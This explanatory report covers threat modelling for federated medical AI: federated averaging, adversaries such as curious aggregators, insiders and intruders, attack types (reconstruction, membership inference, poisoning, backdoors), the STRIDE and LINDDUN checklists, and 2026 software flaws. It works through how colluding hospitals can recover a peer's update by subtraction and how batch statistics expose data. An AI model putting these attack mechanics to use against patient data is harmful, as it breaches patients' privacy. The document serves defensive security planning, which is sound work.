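# Threat modelling for federated medical AI: adversaries, their access, and the cost of successful attacks

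## Federated training in hospitals and the parts of a threat model

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting model changes to a central server, which merges them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind.

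Hospitals have their own reason to want federated training. Even when many patients have a condition, their records are spread across many separate health systems and are hard to bring together, as Boutros (2026) notes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. Spain's data protection agency, AEPD (2025), gives brain tumours as an example in a briefing with the European Data Protection Supervisor. The disease varies so much, and laboratories prepare and stain tissue so differently, that no single site had enough data to train on.

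*Toward a tipping point in federated learning in healthcare and life sciences* (Hagestedt, Hales and colleagues, 2024) names two medical federations that exist outside the laboratory. INTONATE-MS is a public-private consortium for research on multiple sclerosis, and the AISB Consortium joins drug companies that want to train drug-discovery models on their combined data. Hagestedt, Hales and their colleagues work for Apheris, Roche and NVIDIA, and they have a stake in federated learning's success because Apheris and NVIDIA make software for it. Even so, they repeat a recent review's finding that none of the papers it covered gave evidence of a federated platform running in a real healthcare environment.

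A threat model is a written statement of what a system has to protect, who might attack it, and what those attackers can see, know, change and spend. Hagestedt and colleagues want clinicians to help security, privacy and legal specialists write it. All of them need to know what the hospitals and the server send one another.

### One round of training

The model is a program whose output depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Even the small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 1,663,370 weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on examples with known answers. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the error changes as that weight changes. The training program uses it to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

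Call each hospital a site and the central server the aggregator. One round then runs as follows:

1. The aggregator sends every site the current weights and the training program.
2. Each site trains on its own patients. It takes a small batch of records, computes the gradient, moves the weights one step and goes on to the next batch, until it has passed over its records an agreed number of times.
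3. Each site returns an update, which is either its new weights or the difference between them and the weights it received. In a simpler variant the site takes no steps of its own and returns a gradient.
4. The aggregator averages the updates, and a site with more records counts for more.
5. The average becomes the shared model for the next round.

The federation stops after a fixed number of rounds, or once the model performs well enough. McMahan and colleagues call the procedure federated averaging, and Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe it as the most widely used rule for combining updates. When every site takes part, the average is

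$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \cdots + n_K w_K}{n}$$

Here $K$ is the number of sites. Site $k$ has $n_k$ training records and sends back the weights $w_k$, and $n$ is the total number of records across all sites. The new shared weights are $w_{\text{new}}$.

Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, so their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One model weight starts the round at 0.50, and the hospitals return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.90. The new shared value is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57. The smallest hospital changed its own copy of the weight by 0.40, which moved the shared value by 0.04.

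The aggregator receives all three lists of weights before it averages them, so averaging does not hide any hospital's weights from the aggregator. It also cannot count the hospitals' records, so it has to rely on the $n_k$ that each hospital reports.

An update can also combine many training steps. With batches of 50 records and five passes over its data, the largest hospital takes 600 steps before it sends an update. Hagestedt and colleagues advise against sending gradients instead of weights, because doing so protects the training data less well.

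### Where the data sits and what the updates carry

Federated learning keeps patient records in the hospital. The aggregator receives no copies of the X-rays, so a thief who breaks in there won't find them, and AEPD considers it very unlikely that one breach would expose all the personal data behind a model. But the aggregator does receive an update from every site in every round, and the common claim that the data never leaves the hospital doesn't address what someone could work out from those updates.

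A footnote in the paper that named federated learning gives an example of a gradient that reveals private data. Suppose a model's inputs are word counts, with one weight per word, and a phone sends the gradient computed over everything its user has typed. The weight for a word the user never typed has no effect on the error, so its gradient is zero, and the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user did type. If the inputs are diagnosis codes instead, the gradient shows which diagnoses occur among the hospital's patients, or one patient's diagnoses if the hospital computed it from that patient alone.

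McMahan and colleagues expected image models to be harder to attack, since their gradients mix many records and have few informative zeros, but they acknowledged that attacks were still possible. The best-known attempt is gradient inversion, which searches for records that would have produced the observed update. McMahan and colleagues also noted that an update can never contain more information than the raw data. This is a theorem, but it offers little reassurance because an update could still contain all of that information. They added that updates generally contain much less, but a hospital cannot infer from this general tendency how much its own updates contain.

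Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) write in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that the basic method comes with "no formal guarantee of privacy". Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, however, write in a survey that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", although the survey's introduction lists data and gradient leakage among the known attacks. Hagestedt and colleagues call the idea that federation alone protects privacy a common misconception, and cite a published depression-detection model that had no other safeguard.

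The AEPD warns developers not to assume that updates are anonymous, but also says that reconstructing the training data is complicated and in most cases may not be possible. The difficulty depends on the model, the batch size and who attempts the reconstruction, and the agency wants each data controller to assess it case by case.

### Seven things to write down

A threat model makes that assessment concrete by describing one adversary at a time. The example entries below concern six hospitals that train a chest X-ray model through a rented cloud server.

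| Part | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something whose loss or exposure would harm someone | Patients' X-rays, and the fact that a given person was a patient |
| Adversary | The person or organisation that might attack | A cloud company employee with administrator rights on the aggregator |
| Goal | What the adversary wants | To recover recognisable X-rays |
| Knowledge | What the adversary already knows or holds | The model's design, the training settings and a public X-ray collection |
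| Access | What the adversary can observe | Every site's update in every round, with the site's name |
| Capability | What the adversary can change | Nothing; the employee only reads |
| Resources | Money, computing power, skill and time | One graphics processor and a few free months |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the subject a little differently in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. The latest version cited here, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and counts the ability to query a model as a capability. In a federation, it helps to keep access separate from capabilities, because the aggregator can read a great deal in its ordinary job, and reading alone can be enough to do harm.

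Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' knowledge into three grades. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and works through the same interface as ordinary users. Grey-box covers the range in between. Any hospital in a federation starts with grey-box knowledge, because it receives the full weights every round but does not have the other hospitals' records. Auxiliary data, meaning data the attacker already holds, also counts as knowledge. *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on gradient inversion, assumes that the server can get some, since suitable public datasets exist for several learning tasks.

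An adversary's resources tend to get the least attention. *MedHE* (2025), which proposes an encrypted form of federated learning for healthcare, allows its adversary any computation "bounded by polynomial time". This standard cryptographic limit excludes attacks whose computing time grows faster than polynomially with key length. It is enough for reasoning about encryption, but it does not help a hospital judge whether an attack costs fifty euros or five million.

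*MedHE* does set a good example by listing the threats it leaves out: sites that send poisoned updates, attackers who alter messages in transit, and attacks that read secrets from a machine's timing or power use. Readers can therefore see that it does not protect against a dishonest hospital.

### Following the protocol or breaking it

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages it legitimately receives, while a malicious party departs from the protocol. Avent and colleagues apply this distinction to both the aggregator and the sites. An honest-but-curious aggregator reads every update without interfering with training. A malicious aggregator can also tamper with training, for example by sending out altered weights that make the sites' updates more revealing. An honest-but-curious site reads the shared model in the rounds it joins, and a malicious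 site can send back any update it chooses.

The term "honest-but-curious" describes a party's conduct, whatever the motive. It covers both a bored administrator and an intruder who quietly copies the aggregator's logs. *GUIDE* calls this the more realistic assumption about a server and adds that the sites cannot detect such behaviour. The second point is more persuasive, because an attack that leaves no trace in the protocol belongs in every threat model. But the lack of a trace is no reason to assume that an attacker will do no more than read data.

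Papers that consider hospitals or similar institutions differ on which parties to distrust. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) assumes an honest-but-curious server and entirely honest participants, on the grounds that organisations under privacy regulation have little incentive to misbehave. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which covers banks and hospitals, assumes both a curious server and some participants that send corrupted updates because of a local fault, a data-poisoning attack or a compromised endpoint. All three can happen at a hospital with no incentive to misbehave, so the argument from incentives is weak.

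### What the attacks are called

Three attacks go after information about patients. Vassilev and colleagues define them roughly as follows.

- Reconstruction recovers the content of training records, such as a patient's scan, from information that was supposed to be aggregate.
- Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training data. If the model comes from a study of a rare disease, a yes amounts to a diagnosis.
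- Attribute inference fills in a sensitive detail of a training record, such as HIV status, for an attacker who already knows other parts of that record.

Poisoning is interference with a model's training. The attacker corrupts the data that a site trains on or, in a federation, alters the update itself. This can reduce the model's accuracy generally or cause errors on chosen cases. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model make errors only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a small white square in the corner of a scan could make the model report healthy lungs, while it still reads every other scan correctly.

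The NIST taxonomy's treatment of privacy covers leaks from a model after deployment, whatever the training method, but not leaks during training. A hospital that used it as a checklist would consider what outsiders can learn from the finished model but could miss the aggregator, which reads updates throughout training.

### Six hospitals are not a million phones

Much of the research on federated learning concerns federations of phones, called cross-device, rather than federations of organisations, called cross-silo. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) observed in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that existing studies mainly addressed the cross-device setting, and Avent and colleagues assume that setting in their survey unless they say otherwise. The typical figures they give for the two settings differ widely.

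| | Hospitals | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Taking part in one round | Usually all | 50 to 5,000, in a fresh sample |
| Rounds per participant | Every round | Probably one |
| Identity | Known to the aggregator | No identifiers |
| Dropping out mid-round | Rare | 5% or more |
| Data per participant | Many patients | One user |

The first difference is how much influence each participant has. If 1,000 phones with equal amounts of data take part in a round, each contributes a thousandth of the average, whereas each of six equal hospitals contributes a sixth. Avent and colleagues say that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant among phones and yet "have enormous impact" among organisations. They also cite an experiment in which attackers who controlled 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at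 the server. An attacker would need 100,000 phones to control 10% of a population of a million, but a single hospital is already more than 10% of a group of six.

Repeated participation also lets a malicious hospital observe how the shared model responds to one poisoned update and adjust the next, whereas a phone that joins once gets a single attempt. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors fade from the model if the attacker's clients do not take part regularly. This gives some protection to a phone federation, but none to a hospital federation where every member takes part in every round. Repeated participation also weakens privacy, because over 200 rounds the aggregator collects 200 updates computed from the same hospital's patients.

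Defences studied on phones, like attacks, can't be assumed to work the same way in hospitals. Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the aggregator only the sum of the updates, hides one phone's update among thousands, but if only two hospitals take part, either can subtract its own update from the sum to obtain the other's. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result. Phone studies often apply this limit to everything a participant contributes, because each participant is one person. In a hospital federation, each participant contributes data from thousands of patients, so the same guarantee would have to hide the entire hospital's contribution.

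Some of the differences favour hospitals. The members know each other and can sign contracts, so an attacker cannot flood the federation with fake participants, as an attacker can when devices join and leave freely. Hospital federations are also small and reliably connected, so they can use more demanding cryptography. Avent and colleagues note that most custom protocols for training on jointly protected data assume either a few organisations or a few servers that do not collude, and that these protocols are hard to adapt to phones because of the amount of communication they require.

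## Listing what needs protection and who might attack it

Analysts usually draw a system before looking for its adversaries. The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, puts data-flow diagrams before the question of what can go wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows the same order in an exercise about an Indian health service. A data-flow diagram shows the outside parties, the programs that process data, the places that store it and the flows between them. The analyst then adds trust boundaries, which mark where data passes into someone else's control or where different people hold the privileges.

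For a federation the work goes roughly like this:

1. Draw and number everything that holds or moves data. That includes old copies of the model, logs, backups and the site from which hospitals download the training software.
2. Draw a trust boundary wherever control changes hands.
3. List the assets and note which numbered elements hold them.
4. Beside each asset, write down everyone who could reach it, including people who have permission.
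5. Rank the resulting threats. The exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a five-by-five grid of likelihood against impact, and impact counts harm to patients as well as trouble with regulators. Any remaining risk goes on a list, next to the decision that somebody has to take about it.

For the six hospitals that train a chest X-ray model on a rented server, the obvious trust boundary is between each hospital and the server. Another is inside each hospital, between the clinical record system and the research computer. A third is between the consortium's staff, who run the aggregation program, and the cloud company, which owns the machine it runs on. The software supplier and whoever receives the finished model are outside all of these boundaries.

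FLUTE, an EU-funded hospital federation, admits data hubs, which pool the records of several hospitals and take part as one member. HL7 Europe's draft guide for FLUTE, *Requirements Federated Learning and mUlti-party computation Techniques for prostatE cancer*, warns that a hospital that supplies records to a hub may collude with other parties, so a hub needs boundaries of its own.

The trust boundaries an analyst draws determine which adversaries the threat model includes. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, drew eight boundaries and assumed that any flow staying inside one of them was secure. This assumption keeps the analysis manageable, but an analyst who makes it after drawing a single boundary around each hospital excludes the hospital's own staff from the threat model. In *SoK*, a review of privacy in medical language models, Tahera,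 Sidhu and colleagues (2026) rate internal adversaries as having the most operational impact. Engineers look at gradients while debugging and administrators can read caches and server logs, and neither activity looks unusual. The ranking is a judgement from the literature, not a count of incidents, but it is reason enough to draw a further boundary inside each hospital.

### The assets

The list of assets needs finer entries than "patient data". Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, say a threat model should separate leaks of the image itself, the disease label, whether someone was in the training data, the patient's demographics, the institution that sent an update, and biometric patterns such as the layout of retinal blood vessels. The distinction matters because a reconstructed image too blurred for anyone to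 recognise may still reveal a diagnosis, and because a patient can't change their retina after a leak as they could a password.

Some assets belong to the hospital or the consortium rather than to any patient. *MedHE*'s list of attacks includes property inference, in which an attacker works out a hospital's disease rates or patient mix without targeting an individual.

| Asset | Example of harm | Who might reach it |
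|---|---|---|
| Patient records | A recognisable X-ray leaves the hospital | Hospital staff directly; the aggregator by working backwards from updates |
| Membership | An employer learns that someone was in a cancer study | The aggregator, other sites, users of the published model |
| Facts about a site | A rival learns a hospital's case mix | The aggregator, other sites |
| Model weights | A company copies a model it did not help to train | Every site, the aggregator, the cloud host |
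| Correctness | The model misses pneumonia on one brand of scanner | Any site, the aggregator, the software supplier |
| Availability | Training stops, or a clinic loses the service | The cloud host, the aggregator, an intruder |

### The adversaries, one at a time

**The aggregator operator** may be a university, a company or one of the hospitals. It has the best opportunity of any adversary because it receives the updates as part of its job. A company might want commercially useful facts about patients, while a coordinating hospital might want to know how its neighbours compare. A contract helps to deter both only if the operator thinks someone could find out, and reading the updates leaves little trace. A contract still settles who is responsible. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) describes a European pilot whose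 members treated model gradients as pseudonymised data, not anonymous data, and signed agreements like those for a multi-centre clinical trial.

**The cloud host** owns the machine, so its administrators may be able to read the memory and disks. The company has little to gain from doing this and many customers to lose, but a single employee may have different incentives, and a government can compel the company to hand over data. A trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated part of the processor, is meant to keep the host out, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. HL7 Europe lists that manufacturer as possibly malicious and notes that most chip makers are not based in Europe. It suggests combining processors from several manufacturers, so that the protection fails only if all of them are malicious.

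**A participating site** can compete with the others for patients, grants or publications. It receives every new version of the model and chooses what to send back. Deterrence works better here than almost anywhere else because the consortium knows its members and can sue or expel them. This can discourage a hospital's management from attacking, but it doesn't stop malware on the hospital's training computer. Malpetti and colleagues expect members to manipulate training more often than outsiders, but think either group could try to extract information about the data.

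**An insider** is a person at any of these organisations who misuses their access or is careless with it. Tahera and colleagues put clinicians at the low end of capability, since they may expose records by accident while checking the model's predictions. Data scientists and engineers know where the gradients and checkpoints are stored and could copy them quietly. Insiders might misuse their access for money, over a grievance, or out of curiosity about a neighbour's illness. The threat of dismissal deters deliberate misuse if somebody reads the access logs, but it doesn't prevent accidents, and the remedy for those is to keep fewer copies.

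**An outside intruder with stolen credentials** can do whatever the account's owner could do, so the entry should name the account. Tahera and colleagues describe ransomware groups that target aggregation servers for their model checkpoints, and cite the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service as a precedent for hospitals. The motive is usually money. Prosecution is a weak deterrent against someone in another country. Making the theft harder and the stolen account less powerful is more useful, for example with a second login factor and credentials that expire quickly.

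**The software supplier** provides a program that runs beside the patient records in all six hospitals. A reputable supplier has strong reasons not to abuse this position, and liability and outside code review add to them. An intruder has no such reasons and can reach every hospital at once by altering the supplier's release. The supplier can also cause harm by mistake.

**A recipient of the published model** might be an insurer looking for a customer's diagnosis, a competitor, or a researcher who wants to demonstrate a leak. Someone who downloads the weights can experiment in private for as long as they like, whereas someone who queries a hosted service needs an account, which the host can log, limit and close. Licence terms may restrain an identifiable company but are unlikely to restrain an anonymous downloader.

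These parties can also pool what they have. HL7 Europe sets out three possible assumptions: that everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes, that at least a given fraction of the parties is honest, or that honest owners hold at least a given fraction of the data. An earlier platform that FLUTE builds on relies on at least 80% of the parties being honest. With six hospitals and an aggregator, that means at least six of the seven parties (80% of seven is 5.6), so the assumption fails if the aggregator colludes with even one hospital.

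The label "honest-but-curious" does not specify whether parties may collude. In the FLUTE guide it rules out collusion, but *HADES* (Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav, 2026), which proposes partly encrypted training, uses it for a setting in which all but one of the parties may collude. A threat model should specify how many parties may collude and which ones.

### What the checklists catch

STRIDE lists six kinds of threat, and the analyst considers each one for every element of the data-flow diagram. The definitions here follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, which recommends the method to beginners.

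| Category | Meaning | Example in a hospital federation |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A stranger's computer joins as Hospital 4 |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Someone alters an update on its way to the server |
| Repudiation | Doing something and denying it | A hospital denies having sent a harmful update |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to unauthorised parties | An outsider finds stored updates in an open backup |
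| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | The server fails and training stops |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining unauthorised privileges | An account that may only view results starts to train |

Three of the six definitions depend on a lack of authorisation, which suits ordinary hospital software but fits federated learning badly. The aggregator is authorised to receive the updates from which it might reconstruct a scan, and a hospital is authorised to send the update with which it might poison the model. An analyst who applies the definitions literally could miss both threats. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* identifies a related gap in earlier studies, which did not show how to analyse conventional attacks and attacks on models together. It adds the machine-learning assets to the diagram, and tries this approach on a healthcare system.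 Once the training set and the weights are separate elements, the analyst has to consider who could tamper with them.

LINDDUN starts from the same kind of diagram but deals with privacy. The letters of its name stand for seven types of threat. Linking connects separate pieces of data about a person, and identifying reveals who that person is. Non-repudiation leaves someone unable to deny an action, and detecting reveals that someone was involved at all. Data disclosure means collecting or sharing more personal data than necessary. Unawareness and unintervenability covers people who don't know how others use their data or can't control it, and non-compliance covers breaches of laws and standards. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) explains that each type has a threat tree, whose lower branches describe increasingly specific causes. Membership inference fits under detecting. Unawareness includes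 the harm to patients who never learn that their scans trained a model, which can occur without an attacker.

STRIDE and LINDDUN conflict on logs, because STRIDE treats a participant's ability to deny an action as a threat, while under LINDDUN a person's inability to deny one can be a threat. A signed record that Hospital 4 took part in round 80 helps an investigation, but one showing that a named patient's scan was in the batch would create a new privacy risk. The consortium can resolve this by signing records about institutions and leaving patients out of them.

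LINDDUN has no category for wrong predictions or server outages. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) says it also does not fully cover the privacy risks specific to generative models, because its developers designed it for traditional software. An X-ray classifier isn't generative, but it can also retain traces of its training data, so LINDDUN probably doesn't fully cover its privacy risks either.

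MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, supplies the model-specific attacks that STRIDE lacks, but it doesn't replace a conventional analysis. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* began with ATLAS, then added ordinary threats such as unauthorised access and interception of network traffic, along with attacks through conversation with a language model. A hospital can skip the conversational attacks if its model only reads X-rays. None of the three checklists covers why a particular person would attack a particular hospital, so people who know the consortium still have to supply the adversary list.

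### Flaws in the federated software itself

In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced fixes for three flaws in FLARE, the company's software for federated learning. The flaws could allow attackers to tamper with data, expose information or run their own code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes one in the dashboard's user management that could let an attacker get past the authorisation checks without logging in. Another was in how the software unpacks incoming messages, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. These two flaws affected all versions before 2.7.2.

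Two disclosures in June concerned vantage6, an open-source platform for privacy-preserving analysis. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54533* (2026) reports that a malicious analysis program might be able to access other programs' input and output files. Tenable's *CVE-2026-54445* describes an initial administrator account with a weak, predictable password that an administrator might forget to change. Version 5.0.0 fixed both problems.

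Each flaw changes the list of adversaries. The dashboard flaw may let an outside intruder in without stolen credentials. The file-access flaw adds a researcher from an unrelated study whose program runs on the same computer, an adversary the six hospitals might not have considered. With the default password, an attacker needs almost no skill.

Malpetti and colleagues, writing about genetic data, argue that demonstrations of re-identification assume unrealistic access to models and data, and that even basic security measures would make such attacks difficult. This objection is fair as long as those measures work, but the 2026 flaws were in login, permissions and message handling, the same measures it relies on. A threat model should record which version each site runs, who reads the security notices and how long all six sites take to update, even though a disclosed flaw is not evidence that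 anybody attacked a hospital.

### A valid login without a valid approval

A study's approval is also an asset, because a hospital can break the rules even when its software works perfectly and it uses its own credentials. If its ethics approval runs out halfway through a study and its computer keeps training the model, the processing becomes unauthorised under clinical research rules, even though no record has left the building. The results of the whole study may then be invalid.

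In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) built a threat model around an adversary who is an authenticated participant but may lack clinical approval at the moment of a request. This case has been neglected. Of the 89 federated learning methods for healthcare in their earlier review, 87 did not even authenticate the participating computers. The 2026 paper lists four threats.

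| Threat | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised participation | A hospital trains after its approval has expired | Checks on the study, the membership and the dates in every round |
| Privilege misuse | A hospital admitted as an observer sends training updates | Roles that permit only certain actions |
| Accountability evasion | Someone influences a training run without leaving a trace | A signed log entry for every decision |
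| Bypass through missing information | A request leaves out an approval detail and hopes for a default yes | Refusal whenever a check fails or cannot run |

Their platform, FLA³, adds these controls to Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that develops Flower. When hospital $k$ asks to perform action $a$ in study $s$ at time $\tau$, the server applies a rule that can be written as follows:

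$$\text{Allow} = \text{Current}(s,\tau) \wedge \text{Member}(k,s,\tau) \wedge \text{Role}(k,a)$$

All three conditions must hold, because $\wedge$ means "and". "Current" is true if the study has not expired. "Member" is true if the hospital belongs to the study and its membership has not expired. "Role" is true if the hospital's role allows the action. If an approval ends between rounds 120 and 121, the server refuses the hospital at round 121 and leaves its update out of the average. Platforms that set permissions only at enrolment would let the hospital continue.

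Zhang and colleagues tested the rules with 47 requests, including 19 attempts to evade them with missing, malformed or duplicated information. All 47 produced the expected decision. The team developed the policies, the test generator and the engine that evaluates the policies, so the tests show that the software does what its makers intended, but not that it would withstand an outsider's attempts to get around it. Five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia have installed the platform, but live training there was still awaiting approval. The paper's accuracy results come from a simulated federation of 25 blood donation centres.

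According to the paper, the controls do not stop a hospital with valid credentials and approval from sending a malicious update, or prevent mistakes by the people who write the policies by hand. The printed rule may contain such a mistake. It gives each hospital a single role, although the accompanying text lets a hospital participate in one study and only observe another. Under the rule as printed, a hospital with the participant role could train in both.

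Another weakness is that the checks run on the central server, so a malicious aggregator operator could switch them off. Signatures reveal changes to a log entry, but not whether the server failed to write one. FLA³ is therefore a control on the sites, and the aggregator needs a separate control.

### Reading what a paper leaves out

A list of exclusions is useful only if the reader applies it to the paper's headline claims. *MedHE* supports the conclusion that neither a server that follows the protocol nor an eavesdropper on the network can read the hospitals' updates, as long as the encryption holds and neither has the key. The paper excludes dishonest hospitals, so its guarantees don't cover them, but the exclusion doesn't mean that such hospitals are rare.

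The abstract nevertheless presents the system as practical for real medical deployments and able to scale beyond 100 institutions. Adding hospitals makes the excluded threat more likely. If each hospital independently had a 2% chance of a compromised training computer, the chance of at least one would be about 11% among six hospitals and about 87% among 100. The 2% is only an illustration, but the chance rises with the number of hospitals for any figure between zero and 100%.

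*HADES* leaves a gap at the prediction stage. Kaynak and colleagues encrypt the part of the model that handles the most sensitive features and train the rest unencrypted. They promise that, during training, parties who follow the protocol should not be able to learn another party's protected data, even if all but one of them collude. The paper excludes attacks that exploit the model's predictions. Yet in the system it describes, a participant or a cloud provider hosts the finished model, and it lists prediction among the stages at which the parties must prevent reconstruction.

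A hospital may therefore rely on *HADES* to protect the encrypted features during training, if it assumes that everyone follows the protocol. The paper does not show whether the hosted model's answers are safe to give to outsiders, so the hospital cannot assume that they are. The six hospitals would have to write a separate entry for the people who query the model, and then either find a defence or record who decided to accept the risk.

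## Recording what each party sees during training and after release

A stranger who queries the finished X-ray model and an employee who runs the aggregator may both want the same patient's scan, but they see very different information. An access table records these differences, with a row for each party and a column for each kind of information. The table below describes the simplest form of federation, in which every site takes part in every round and encrypts its connection, and the aggregator can see each site's updates.

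| | Individual updates | Sums of updates | Successive shared models | Normalisation statistics | Sample counts | Timing | Final weights | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator | All | Yes | Yes | Every site's | Every site's, as reported | When each update arrives | Yes | For any input |
| One site | Its own | By subtraction | Yes | Its own and the average | Its own | When each round ends | Yes | For any input |
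| Colluding sites | Their own, plus the last site's if only one stays out | By subtraction | Yes | Their own and the average | Their own | When each round ends | Yes | For any input |
| Network eavesdropper | No | No | No | No | A rough estimate | Size and time of every message | No | No |
| Holder of the released weights | No | No | Only with old copies | Final averages | Only if published | No | Yes | For any input |
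| User of a query service | No | No | No | No | Only if published | Response times | No | Whatever the service returns |

An output score is the number a model assigns to a possible answer, such as 0.97 for pneumonia. Anyone with the weights can compute the scores for any scan.

Each site can calculate the sum of the updates (strictly, their average) by subtracting the last shared model from the new one, although it is never sent the sum itself. Secure aggregation changes the aggregator's first cell from "All" to "No" but leaves the sites' rows unchanged, because every site still receives each new model.

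The entries in an eavesdropper's row depend on whether the traffic is encrypted. Without encryption, someone who taps one hospital's line sees that hospital's updates and every shared model, which is what the aggregator sees for a single site.

### Normalisation statistics and timing

Many image models contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer rescales its signals using the mean and variance of the current batch of scans, and it keeps a running average of both for later use. If these running averages travel with the weights, the aggregator can work back to the batch, as Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) show in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. With the usual setting, the new running mean is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the batch's own mean, so

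$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}$$

The aggregator can calculate the mean of a hospital's batch exactly only if the hospital took a single training step, because the aggregator knows the running mean it sent out. For example, if each step gives the new batch a weight of 0.1 and the running mean rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the batch had a mean of 3.0. After 600 steps, the running mean blends hundreds of batches, with the most recent counting most.

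Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length or when it was sent. An uncompressed update for a model with 1,663,370 weights, at four bytes each, is about 6.7 megabytes, so its length alone reveals the model's size. *FLARE* (2025) infers the model's architecture from this kind of traffic data, and cites earlier work in which training time revealed the size of a dataset. *FLINT* (2026) needs even less, since it identifies the architecture from scheduling signals that a 5G network broadcasts. That could matter for a mobile screening unit, though not for a hospital on a fixed line. Both attacks reveal the model's design, which other attacks need, but neither recovers anything about a patient.

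### Recovering an update by subtraction

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 records and train a model with a single weight.

| Hospital | Share of records | Update | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.45 |

All three see the shared weight rise by 0.45. B can subtract its own 0.10, which leaves 0.35, the sum of A's and C's contributions. It can't separate them, because updates of 0.8 from A and −0.2 from C would give 0.35, but so would 0.6 and 0.2. If A and B pool their contributions, they can subtract both 0.40 and 0.10, which leaves −0.05. Dividing that by C's share of 0.25 gives C's exact update, −0.2. A real update has millions of numbers, and the same arithmetic works on each.

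If C had never joined, A's share would be two thirds and B's one third, and the weight would rise by 0.667. B would subtract its own 0.133 and divide the remaining 0.533 by two thirds to get A's 0.8. With two sites, each can always recover the other's update. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires at least three. Real federations can be this small. Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, advised a pilot with two healthcare providers.

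For any number of sites, the update of site $j$ is

$$u_j = \frac{n}{n_j}\left(\bar{u} - \sum_{k \neq j} \frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k\right)$$

where $u_k$ is the update from site $k$, $\bar{u}$ is the change in the shared model, and $n_k$ and $n$ are the site's and the federation's record counts. Hiding individual updates therefore fails whenever all sites but one collude. Better cryptography can't fix this, because the colluders use only their own updates and a result that they are supposed to receive. Zhao and Sun (2021), in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, reach the same limit for an aggregator that colludes with the sites, and remark that in this case "there is nothing to hide".

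The first of the rule's two conditions is plain averaging. If the aggregator took the median of the three updates instead, the weight would rise by 0.4, and A and B would learn only that C's update was 0.4 or lower. If the aggregator added random noise to the average, A and B could still estimate C's update, but with four times the noise, because they divide by 0.25.

The second condition is that the colluders know the weights in the average, which are each site's share of the records. Suppose A and B don't know how many records C has. If they guess 1,000, they get −0.2, and if they guess 2,000, they get 0.125. This uncertainty gives C little protection, because the same unknown number applies to the whole model and the attackers can try plausible values. Wilson (2025), in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, suggests that attackers can test each guess at the total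 by checking whether it correctly reconstructs their own images, which are also in the average. The same test works for an unknown learning rate, the number that scales each training step. A consortium may also publish each hospital's patient count with its results.

Secure aggregation can at least hide each site's record count from the aggregator. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that a site can apply its weight to its update before the protocol hides the update. The site could also send its record count as another hidden number, so that the aggregator would see only the totals across sites.

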